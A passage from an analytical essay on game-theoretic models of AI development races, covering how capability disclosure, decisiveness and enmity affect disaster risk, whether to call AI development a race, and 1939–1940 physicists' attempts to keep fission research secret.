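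The value of μ affects how much disclosure can lower or raise the risk. With an enmity of 1, a leader with a capability of 1.5 is already fairly careful, and its risk before disclosure is 25%. Disclosure can lower that risk by at most 25 percentage points if the rival is distant, or raise it by up to 75 if the rival is very close. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader with a capability of 0.4 has a 73% risk before disclosure, which disclosure can lower by up to 53 points or raise by at most 27.

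Armstrong and colleagues also explain why full disclosure raises the risk when μ is large. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take big risks, but a weak team wins only if every team is weak. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader takes big risks if the runner-up is close behind, which happens much more often. At an enmity of 1 and a μ of 10, the risk is 1.3% with private knowledge and 9.7% with full disclosure. They suggest encouraging teams to share information when capability and enmity are low, and keeping it secret when either is higher. They add that secrecy can interfere with the trust that an agreement would need.

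Most of the rise in the first case happens before anyone learns about a rival. The risk goes from 0% to 33% when teams learn their own capability, and rises only 9 percentage points more when they learn each other's. A test that shows a developer how good its own system is could therefore raise the risk even if no competitor saw the result. But a developer that already measures its systems can't unlearn what it knows, so a researcher deciding whether to publish should usually compare the last two columns.

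The number of teams can also matter more than what they know. With five teams instead of two, the risks in the first case become 60%, 67% and 67%. A researcher worried about publishing a capability ranking might do better to ask whether it would attract new competitors.

### When a small lead no longer guarantees victory

In the subtraction model, a team with even a slight lead is certain to win. Two equally capable teams therefore have a reason to cut their precautions to nothing, since each cut, however small, turns a loss into a win. Real research involves luck, and a team that is slightly behind may still win.

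Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager add luck to the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Two states compete, with the same random capabilities, precautions and enmity as before. A state's chance of winning now follows a logistic contest function, 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where exp is the exponential function, *d* is the state's lead in score and *m* is decisiveness. When decisiveness is 0, each state has an equal chance of winning, and as *m* grows without limit, the formula approaches the 2013 model.

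The difference is easy to see when two rivals are equally capable and know it. If one reduces its precautions by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *md*/4, which raises its expected payoff by *se* × *md*/4. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by *d*/2, because it wins half the time. The two effects balance at *s* = 2/(*me*), again with a maximum of 1. The last two columns of the table use an enmity of 0.9.

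| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Precautions of two equal rivals | Their risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 | 0% |
| 6 | 65% | 0.37 | 63% |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 | 89% |
| No limit | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that disclosure leads rivals to compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but to cut precautions if they learn that they are close. Theеffect on close rivals weakens quickly as decisiveness falls, because it depends on tiny cuts in precautions deciding the race. The danger changes more slowly when knowledge is private, meaning that each state knows only its own capability. In that case it comes from weak states taking risks without knowing whom they face, and the typical winner and loser aren't closely matched anyway. Below some level of decisiveness, disclosure is therefore safer than private knowledge. An earlier version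 of the paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, concludes in its abstract that the 2013 finding about public and private knowledge "only holds under high decisiveness". At every level of decisiveness, a state's ignorance of its own capability remains at least as safe as private knowledge.

In the August 2023 draft, a graph shows private knowledge as riskier when decisiveness is below 6 and public knowledge as riskier above that. This threshold can change with the model's other inputs, so it is not a general property of technology races. The graph uses an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44. With these values, the 2013 formulas, which assume unlimited decisiveness, give a risk of about 49.5% for both private and public knowledge. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 0.5, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in the 2013 model.

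Decisiveness is also hard to measure because it multiplies a lead in score, and nobody knows how many points of score a month's lead or a thousand extra chips would be worth. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that it is hard to quantify and suggest judging it from how sure the competitors sound about the remaining steps. A race is probably less decisive early on or in an unfamiliar field, and more decisive near the end or when the new technology is a version of an old one. They illustrate this with the race for the atomic bomb, including the growing secrecy around nuclear fission.

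If competitors act on their beliefs about decisiveness, a report that makes progress sound rapid and certain could make them less careful, even if it reveals nothing about anyone's capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about a new technology may increase risk in this way. Forecasters with wide uncertainty should therefore state it in the headline, because it helps make the forecast less dangerous.

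### Deciding about a single finding

Both models compare long-run averages over every possible gap, so their results may not apply to an analyst who has already measured a particular gap.

Suppose that Alder and Birch each know only their own capability, decisiveness has no limit and enmity is 1. Alder has a capability of 1.5, so it takes precautions of 0.75 and wins with a 25% risk of disaster. If the analyst finds that Birch's capability is 1.3 and publishes this, the gap is 0.2, so Alder cuts its precautions to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. If she publishes that Birch's capability is 0.4, the gap is 1.1 and the risk falls to zero. The average risk is 33% if she stays silent and 42% if she publishes, so relying on the averages would have led her to stay silent in both cases, which would have been wrong in the second.

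However, she can't publish only the wide gaps. If she measures the gap every year and competitors know it, they will soon take a missing report as a sign that the race is close. A group that plans to publish regularly has to choose a rule before it knows the results, so the averages are the right numbers to use. A group with one unexpected finding that nobody is waiting for can consider the effect of publishing that particular finding.

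Competitors may also be mistaken about each other's capabilities, which neither of the two information cases covers. Suppose Alder thinks that Birch's capability is 0.7 when it is really 1.3. Alder takes precautions of 0.8, expecting a 20% risk. If Birch knows the truth, it can take precautions just under 0.6 and win, with a risk of a little over 40%. Publishing the real gap would raise the risk to 80%. If Alder instead believed that a distant Birch was close behind, it would be running an unnecessary 80% risk, and learning the truth would lead it to take more precautions. So before deciding whether to publish, the analyst needs to find out what the competitors currently believe. She may learn more about that from interviews or public statements than from another run of the model.

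Revealing a wide gap in capabilities may also fail to calm rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Hostility also matters in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of when states deploy technologies before learning how to make them safe. There, a lagging state holds back until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it isn't very capable. The argument that revealing a wide gap reassures rivals therefore needs a check on enmity before anyone relies on it.

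Finally, these models treat disclosure as revealing how capable someone is, but a real publication often reveals how they became capable. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* includes an extreme case of such publication, in which every laboratory publishes all its capability findings at once. No laboratory can then get ahead, so hurrying does not improve its chance of the prize, and all of them slow to the pace they would have chosen together. The author, Li Gan, gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this: they come late, laboratories keep some research private, and the findings also reach foreign rivals. A partial release that helps only one follower catch up could produce the close race that the analyst fears.

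### What the models leave out

In both models, each competitor chooses its precautions once. Real developers watch one another for years and can respond to each other's moves, as the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment did. Repeated choices also make cooperation possible, because a competitor can promise to be careful for as long as others are, though it must be able to check that they are. Gan reports that in Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave agreements out of their model but suggest that future work include them, because information could then sometimes make states better off by letting them respond to each other's behaviour.

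The competitors also can only race, not sabotage a rival, spy on it, sign a treaty or drop out. A disclosure that looks safe in the model might prompt an attack, and one that looks dangerous might lead two governments to negotiate. The model also fixes enmity in advance, although an exchange of information could change it. Suppose two teams with a μ of 2 and an enmity of 1 open their programmes to each other. If enmity stays at 1, the risk rises from 33% to 42%. If the openness builds enough trust to halve enmity, the risk falls to 23%. The effect on trust, which neither model predicts, would then matter more than the effect on knowledge.

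Another simplification is that only the winner can cause a disaster. Several companies already release powerful AI systems, and any of them might cause harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine a version in which the loser's precautions also affect the risk. The more those precautions matter, the greater the risk, whatever the states know about each other. This is because the loser tends to be less capable and take less care, and each state has less reason to be careful when the benefit of its precautions depends partly on someone else.

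The models simplify even the precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that each unit of safety reduces performance by the same amount and that states know exactly what their safety research achieves, and they call both assumptions restrictive. Armstrong and colleagues call their model simplified and name several refinements, such as fuzzy information, unequal enmities and uncertain safety levels, but they still think it gives useful insights. That seems right if the insight is about a mechanism, for example that close rivals who know they are close have more reason to take fewer precautions. The percentages depend on μ, enmity and decisiveness, which nobody has measured for an AI race, so a "42%" quoted in a policy paper would reflect the values chosen for the model.

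A sensible use of the models is to search for the assumptions under which the plan would backfire. The analyst might find that publishing raises the risk only if enmity is above 0.5 and a small lead nearly guarantees victory. She can then ask people who know the two companies whether both conditions hold. If those people disagree with each other, she learns that the model can't settle the matter, which is better than trusting the result from a single set of inputs.

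### How much one input can change a headline result

Gan's paper shows what such a search can find, since he reruns his model with different inputs and reports what changes. In the model, three laboratories divide their compute between research and other uses, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three would have earned. They hurry because they are competing for commercial leadership and because each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, since the rest falls on its two rivals. Gan compares this race with a common rule under which every laboratory gives the same share of its compute to research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff.

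He assumes that development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure he takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then repeats the calculation with 25%.

| Result | If the assumed chance is 75% | If the assumed chance is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Difference between racing and the common rule | 69 points | 21 points |
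| Share of that difference closed by removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Share closed by removing it second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

At 75%, the contest appears to be the main cause. At 25%, the average drops below half, and the danger that laboratories impose on one another becomes the larger cause. A reader who accepts the 75% figure might focus on shrinking the prize, while one who accepts 25% might prefer to make each laboratory pay for the risk it creates.

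The shift comes from how Gan fits the model. He assumes that racing laboratories put half their compute into research, then sets the contest's reward for a head start at whatever level would explain that choice, rather than measuring it. When the danger is high, each month of delay would add a lot of safety, so only a large reward can explain why nobody waits. When the danger is low, delay adds less safety and a smaller reward is enough. Below an assumed chance of about 11.8%, no level of reward makes the laboratories settle on half. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10%. He argues that the number for his model should be higher than these general estimates because it applies only if development goes ahead at full speed. This is a fair point, but it doesn't show how much higher the number should be.

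The results also depend on how decisive a head start is. In the baseline, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. If a head start is half as decisive, research falls from 50% of compute to 8% and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. If it is twice as decisive, research rises to the maximum of 95% and the chance of catastrophe to 81%. Racing is more dangerous than the common rule in all of these cases, so it is much safer to cite Gan for the direction of that comparison than for a percentage.

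### Checking one model against another

The claim that more competitors add risk is fairly robust, since it holds in models that start from different assumptions, but it has exceptions. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they shift towards speed, which makes AGI more likely to bring catastrophe when it arrives. Gan gets a similar result although he gives each additional laboratory its own compute. Armstrong and colleagues also find that more teams usually mean more danger. But at an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, when teams know only their own capability, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because five teams are less likely to all be weak.

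The effect of giving firms more resources is much more conditional. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical number of firms. Below it, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI, while above it, firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to harm it more than help it. Dziuda explains in an announcement by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they also make it more dangerous depends on which side of the critical number the industry is on. According to the announcement, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because the firms can then spend more on both safety and speed. A researcher who wants to cite the paper in favour of restricting compute therefore has to argue that the industry has too many firms for this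 to happen.

The models differ on how rivals respond when one developer slows down. According to the announcement, if a firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer path, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model with three laboratories, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down themselves if the prize is more than three times what each laboratory would be worth without it, and by speeding up if it is less. In his baseline the prize is exactly three times that worth, so rivals don't respond to a small slowdown. When one laboratory cuts its research almost to nothing, the others cut theirs from 50% of compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A researcher who publishes advice to slow down unilaterally should say which of these responses the advice depends on.

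## Deciding whether to call AI development a race

A race model assumes that competitors can gain by going faster. Calling real AI development a race implies that this assumption is true, and many people who hear the word will never see the model.

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) examines the risks of calling AI development a race as well as the risks of an actual race. The two Cambridge researchers wrote it in November 2017, the year China's government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. They were concerned that competition, or the belief in it, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They accepted that race talk partly reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of talented researchers, but they looked for other ways to describe efforts to build powerful AI that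 might encourage collaboration. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethics guidelines, cites them and argues that a race makes precautions less likely whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2026 book chapter discussing the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence in order to dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

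The objection to calling AI development a race combines three claims: that the description is false, that it changes what competitors do, and that it displaces cooperation. Each claim needs its own evidence, because the description could provoke people even if it is true, or have no effect even if it is false.

### Whether China is racing

Much of the evidence against calling AI development a race comes from China's published plans. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways to develop general AI. The government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power, which the article describes as necessary for a serious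 state effort to build AGI. The article's author wrote a paper on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the article isn't independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view.

Rendall and colleagues add that they don't see in AI development the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also doubt that the United States has raced consistently, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China under certain conditions.

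The evidence counts against the specific claim that the Chinese state is sprinting towards superintelligence. But public plans can't rule out a secret one, and the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. The evidence also has much less bearing on competition between companies. In a working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. If an author writes "the AI race" without naming the competitors, readers can mistake rivalry between companies for evidence about governments.

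Calling AI development a race can also obscure what the competitors are supposed to win. In a post from the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz divides the case for an American race into four claims: that AI could give a superpower the means to dominate the world, that it would be good for the United States to have those means first, that it could get them soon enough to make the effort worthwhile, and that trying would be its best option even after rivals responded. According to Mateusz, people usually argue about the last claim and take the others for granted. But someone could believe that AI will be extremely powerful and still doubt that it will let one country impose its values on another. As Mateusz points out, the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but failed in both wars.

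### Racing when it doesn't pay

Even if all AI developers are going fast, speed may not be in their interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) compares them to chess champions who misunderstand how to win an event and play hard at chess when all the prizes are for checkers. She also compares them to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

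Katja Grace, who also led the 2016 survey of AI researchers, thinks the distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing large risks on everyone else and giving up on coordinating with rivals, who they assume will never slow down. Both justifications depend on incentives that reward speed, not just on the fact that people are hurrying.

Grace had made a related argument in TIME in 2023. In a classic arms race, one side could in theory get ahead and win, but with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself". She imagined a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach them by stepping carefully, but one person sprints because he thinks Bob might sprint too and would be less careful.

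RAND's prisoner's dilemma model leaves out part of this danger because its penalty for a higher catastrophe risk is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. In the model, a country whose rival is already accelerating therefore adds no danger by joining in, but in the danger described here, each additional country that accelerates increases the risk. The table keeps the earlier invented payoffs for coming first and second, and its last row adds a penalty for each country that accelerates. The numbers in brackets show the payoff from the better choice compared with the other.

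| Cost that both countries bear | Best choice if the rival stays careful | Best choice if the rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| 15 if one or both accelerate | Stay careful (70 against 67) | Accelerate (55 against 43) |
| 15 for each country that accelerates | Stay careful (70 against 67) | Stay careful (43 against 40) |

With the single cost of 10 from the earlier example, the countries will race whether or not anyone calls the situation a race. If each country that accelerates instead faces a cost of 15, neither should race even if the other does. If both race anyway, they are making the mistake Grace describes, and calling the situation a race could encourage it.

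With a single cost of 15, calling AI development a race could start one between two countries that both reason correctly. Each country should accelerate if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that its rival will. Suppose American officials put that chance at 10%, then read several reports about China's race to AGI and raise their estimate to 30%. They should now accelerate, although nothing in China has changed. If Chinese officials notice, they have a reason to accelerate too, and the reports will seem to have been accurate.

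### Whether race talk changes decisions

Several writers think that treating AI development as a race could help start one. Rendall and colleagues think that China may feel compelled to race if the race narrative takes hold, even if it isn't racing now. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argues that an us-versus-them framing wins government support for AI but also gives China a reason to join in. Mateusz warns that a crash American programme could trigger the race it was meant to respond to. These predictions are plausible, but they aren't observed cases of a government speeding up AI development because people called it a race.

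It is easier to show that people use the word "race" to win arguments. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how officials and AI companies use the idea of an arms race to argue against regulation, particularly in the United States and China. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing on "Winning the AI Race", he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to copy European rules. In 2024 a campaign against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them, warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer also counts more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan.

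People who make these arguments must expect them to work, but that doesn't show how often they do. A company that dislikes a safety bill would probably oppose it anyway and could use a different argument. Officials can also recognise the tactic. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch.

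The evidence that race talk crowds out cooperation is mostly testimony. Kwan Yee Ng, who works on international AI governance at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Transformer that the framing leaves less room for meaningful policy and engagement. The most specific example comes from a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, held just after the release of the American AI Action Plan, whose opening line said the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. On this account, the harm happens because opponents of Chinese safety rules can use American language to support their case. But that language came from a government, and a journal article may not have had the same effect.

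Calling AI development a race doesn't rule out cooperation either. Transformer reports that the two governments were considering official talks about AI, and fear of a dangerous race could be one reason to hold them. To show that this language crowds out cooperation, a researcher would need to find a proposal that officials dropped, or never made, because they saw the other country as an opponent in a race.

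### Reasons to keep the word

Many people who study the subject think the competition is real. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects expert papers debating whether the greatest danger comes from a rapid race or from the ambiguous period before AGI. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin says that competition with China and its risks are real, although he questions parts of the usual story about a decisive race for AGI. A researcher who refuses to mention competition may therefore give a less accurate picture than one who calls it a race.

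Political and business leaders also describe AI as a race without prompting from researchers. Donald Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Mark Zuckerberg warned senators in 2018 that strict rules could make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors. One more academic title with "race" in it probably has very little effect on people who already talk like this. The effect could be larger if the paper gives them something new, such as an apparently neutral finding that slowing down is too risky for either side.

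Avoiding the word "race" can also hide the danger. A reader who sees "technological competition" instead may think of companies that make better products at lower prices, and miss that competitors might gain by cutting precautions and that the resulting disaster could hurt everyone. "Race" suggests some of this, so an author who drops it has to explain the danger in some other way.

Replacing the word "race" with a new slogan may not help much. An article from the Lowy Institute objects that there is no race with a clear end point, and says instead that the United States and China need to "win the AI future". That phrase drops the end point but still implies a contest to be won. A Lawfare article makes two objections that are more useful because readers can check them. It says that military AI has no fixed end point, and that knowledge about AI leaks so easily that a leader often speeds up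 its competitors. An author who agrees could state these points whether or not the title uses the word "race".

### Experiments on names and messages

In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) tested whether a game's name alone can change how people play it. Stanford undergraduates played several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Half heard it called the Wall Street Game and half the Community Game. A second experiment, run in Hebrew with Israeli pilots, used names with similar associations.

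According to Mitchell Hamline's *Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024), players of the Community Game were much more likely to cooperate than players of the Wall Street Game, most of whom ended up with fewer points. The name made a difference even in the first round, before players had seen what their opponents would do. Liberman and colleagues also asked other people to predict the players' choices from their reputations. These people could not distinguish the players who cooperated from those who didn't, and they greatly underestimated the effect of the name.

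This is good evidence that a label can affect cooperation when people have little else to go on. It doesn't show what "race" would do compared with a neutral description. Both names had strong associations, so "Wall Street" may have discouraged cooperation, "Community" may have encouraged it, or both. The two players in a game also heard the same name, so each could expect it to influence the other. Readers of an American paper and readers of a Chinese translation may not share such expectations.

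Governments can also watch a rival's budgets, purchases and public statements for years, and a label should matter less as they learn more. A company's decision involves managers, lawyers and investors, who may disagree. The experiment is most relevant early in a rivalry, when leaders know little about each other's plans and still have to decide what sort of situation they are in.

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a 2019 report, describes an experiment on attitudes to AI itself. All the American respondents read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some also read one of three short news articles. One quoted a security official and urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk and warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The third contained the same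 warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI to benefit everyone.

Respondents then said how far they agreed with two statements, one for spending more on military AI even if this made the arms race worse, and one for working hard to cooperate with China even if the United States gave up some of its advantages. The articles made little difference, except that the Musk article reduced agreement with the spending statement by 27%.

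That exception suggests that someone can use the words "arms race" to argue against racing. But it is weak evidence, partly because the Hawking article gave the same warning about war without a similar effect. There were also six comparisons, three articles for each of two statements. If none of the articles had an effect, six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time.

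Everyone in the experiment read the phrase "arms race", so it measures the effect of a further message after people have heard that an arms race is starting, not the effect of the phrase itself. An author writing today is in a similar situation, since most officials have heard about the race many times.

Recent polls show how much the results can depend on the question. When the Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June, only 22% said it was not too important or not at all important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* similarly concludes that public opinion broadly matches the White House's picture of a race for dominance. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 most voters preferred stricter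 rules, even if China might take the lead as a result. These findings are compatible, because people can want the United States to lead and still care more about safety.

The pollsters didn't randomly assign people to different wordings, so these polls can't measure the effect of race language. The respondents also don't set a company's testing schedule or a country's military budget. Public opinion can still influence which laws politicians think they can pass, so the polls are more useful for writing about regulation than for predicting how a rival laboratory will react.

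### Rewriting an abstract

Suppose two researchers want governments to inspect each other's data centres. They use RAND's model and assume that a country that accelerates alone has a 70% chance of being first. They write this abstract:

> *The Last Race.* The United States and China are racing to build AGI, and the winner will dominate the century. We model this race and show that slowing down is too risky for either side. Both governments must accept inspections of their data centres before it is too late.

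The abstract treats the prize and China's intentions as facts, although the researchers studied neither. It also leaves out the condition behind their main result. A more careful version might be:

> *When Would Two Governments Hurry to Build AGI?* We model two governments that each want to build AGI before the other. Each can develop it carefully or go faster with less testing. We assume that one of them will succeed, that going faster alone raises a government's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, and that both face a greater risk of catastrophe if either goes faster. Going faster against a careful rival is then worthwhile only if the expected harm from the added risk is less than a fifth of what a government gains by coming first instead of second. If the expected harm is greater, each government does best to stay careful as long as it is confident enough that the other will, and data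 centre inspections could provide that confidence. If it is smaller, keeping both governments careful would require penalties as well as inspections. We have not estimated the expected harm or studied whether the United States or China is trying to be first.

A reader can now disagree with a particular assumption, and an official who wants to go faster can't quote the researchers as having shown that slowing down is too risky for anyone. The rewriting also exposes a gap in their argument. If each side would gain by accelerating against a careful rival, inspections alone wouldn't stop them from doing so in this one-round model. Their proposal works best if neither side would gain that way, a possibility the original abstract denied.

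The new abstract is more than three times as long and much harder to remember. A busy official might ignore it and read a bolder paper that recommends racing. Someone searching for work on the AI race might not find it, though the researchers could fix that by adding "AI race" as a keyword. If they later found strong evidence that both governments were racing, the new abstract would be too cautious, and they should report what they had found.

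The rewrite also loses the original's urgency. The researchers could restore some of it by describing what a catastrophe would do to both countries, which would give officials a reason to act without promising anyone a victory.

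## Comparing the worry with past cases

To show that a piece of research sped up a race, someone has to establish four things. The research must have come out before the decision it supposedly caused, and close enough to that decision to matter. A citation, a letter or testimony must prove that the people who made the decision had read or heard about the research. Their plans must have changed afterwards. Finally, nothing else happening at the time must have been enough to change their plans in the same way.

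The last condition is the hardest to meet, because governments and companies rarely speed up for a single reason. A government might speed up after a rival tests a missile in the same month that an alarming report is published. If the test alone would have been enough, the report made no difference. If the government would have ignored either one alone, both made a difference. Letters and minutes from the time can sometimes show which case applies. Memoirs are less reliable, since people tend to remember their reasons as better than they were.

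Historians have spent decades collecting such evidence about nuclear weapons, so the best-documented cases come from there.

### Physicists who tried to keep fission secret

In December 1938 chemists in Germany discovered fission, in which a neutron splits the nucleus of a uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been looking for something like it since 1933. If each split atom released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split more atoms, and this chain reaction might power a bomb.

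In January 1939 Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!", according to Weart's 1976 article *Scientists with a secret*, which is based on the physicists' own papers. Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi wanted to play down a remote possibility, and Szilard wanted to assume it was real and take precautions.

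By mid-March, teams at Columbia and in Paris had each found that fission releases neutrons. The Paris team, led by Frédéric Joliot, published straight away. The Columbia team sent off its papers the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, but then asked the journal not to print them. Szilard and his friends now proposed a wider agreement. Physicists would go on submitting papers to journals, which would delay printing but record the date so that nobody lost credit for a discovery. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the results privately.

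Most of the people they approached agreed. Fermi disliked the plan but accepted the majority's view. Two prominent British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised their support, as did a rival group in Washington and the editor of the main American physics journal. Niels Bohr of Denmark went along with it, although he doubted that fission could make a devastating bomb or that anyone could keep it secret.

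Joliot's team refused, calling the proposal "very reasonable" but too late. They had heard about it only from two refugees with little standing, and Fermi had written to Joliot in February without mentioning secrecy. They expected other laboratories to break the agreement and take the credit, in which case they could lose funding for nuclear power. They also thought a bomb was many years away, and a news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already announced the same discovery. Smyth's official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes the refusal only to an American letter published before everyone had joined the agreement.

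On 22 April 1939 Joliot's team published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons, which made a chain reaction look likely. The true figure is about 2.5. Weart reports that the paper led George Thomson to decide to warn the British government, and that three German scientists wrote to their authorities. Toby Ord (2022) writes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that a secret German meeting on fission took place on 29 April, a week after publication, and that a project in the war office followed immediately.

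The paper therefore came at the right time, reached people who could alert governments, and preceded a change in official plans. It is less clear whether something else would have produced the same change. Ord notes that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of a fission chain reaction within about a week of one another, so the idea could not have stayed secret for long. The measurement was harder to make, though. Weart says that only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment, and it was willing to keep quiet. The French paper probably brought official work forward, but nobody knows by how many months.

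### What secrecy kept from Germany

American physicists had more success with secrecy in 1940. Szilard persuaded several colleagues to withhold papers, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin organised a committee that screened fission research for the journals. Some important work still appeared in print. The table shows what happened to four findings.

| Finding | What its authors did | What happened in Germany |
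|---|---|---|
| Each fission releases several neutrons. | Joliot's team published it in April 1939. | Scientists alerted the authorities, and an official project began. |
| Carbon absorbs few neutrons. | Fermi and Herbert Anderson withheld it in spring 1940. | Scientists tested German graphite, a form of carbon, and decided against it. |
| A reactor could make plutonium, which could fuel a bomb. | Louis Turner of Princeton withheld it in May 1940. | Scientists had the same idea by July 1940. |
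| Neutrons can turn uranium into neptunium, the step before plutonium. | Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published it in June 1940. | Scientists read the paper, but no bomb project followed. |

The case for secrecy rests mostly on the carbon measurement. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so they split uranium more easily. Graphite, a form of carbon, works if it absorbs very few neutrons. The main alternative was heavy water, which was extremely scarce. Weart argues that publishing the American measurement might have changed the course of the war, because German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and then never got enough heavy water.

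Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) reject this account in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They recalculated the wartime measurements using modern physics. The figures are in millibarns, and a higher figure means that a material absorbs more neutrons.

| Material | Absorption in millibarns |
|---|---|
| Pure carbon | 3.2 |
| American graphites | 4.1 to 5.5 |
| The best graphite that Germany made in quantity | 7.7 |

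A German theorist had calculated that the moderator could absorb at most 7.8 millibarns for a reactor to have any chance of working. In January 1941, the physicist Walther Bothe measured the German graphite at 9.2. His figure was about 20% too high, but he was right that the material was impractical, because it contained too much boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons. American physicists solved the problem in 1942 when they came across unusually pure petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite, from an oil company in Pennsylvania. Germany had no equivalent, and its steelmakers were desperately short of any kind of coke.

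Publication would also have told the Germans less than Weart's account implies. Werner Heisenberg, their leading theorist, had already predicted a value of 3 millibarns for pure carbon in 1939. Fermi withheld a figure of 3.0, which Park and colleagues think he reached through experimental error. Publishing it might have encouraged Germany to look for purer graphite, but a physicist in Göttingen identified the boron within a few months of Bothe's experiment, and Germany still did not build a graphite reactor. Ord still accepts that Germany misjudged graphite. He adds that Soviet scientists correctly described its properties in an American journal in 1940, but the countries that needed the information seem to have missed it.

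Ord thinks the same countries missed the neptunium paper, but Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, found that German scientists read it. One of them had expected neptunium itself to be the bomb material until reading the paper. Yet a German army review in February 1942 described the new explosive as promising but reported no work on it. Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany started a programme to study nuclear energy but never one to build a bomb.

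*New report* (MIRI, 2015) summarises a study of Szilard that Katja Grace wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It concludes that he probably slowed the German project, on average over the ways events might have gone, but that this may have made little difference because Germany was far behind for other reasons. This seems a fair judgement. In 1940 Szilard could not have known what coke Germany had or what its army would decide, so withholding the papers was a reasonable precaution even if it changed very little.

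Keeping research secret also revealed information. According to Ord, the Soviet Union realised in 1940 that the United States must be working on a bomb because the names of prominent scientists had disappeared from the journals. After the war, the American government removed a sentence about a technical problem with reactors from the second release of its official history. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and learned that the problem was important.

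### Warnings about a German bomb

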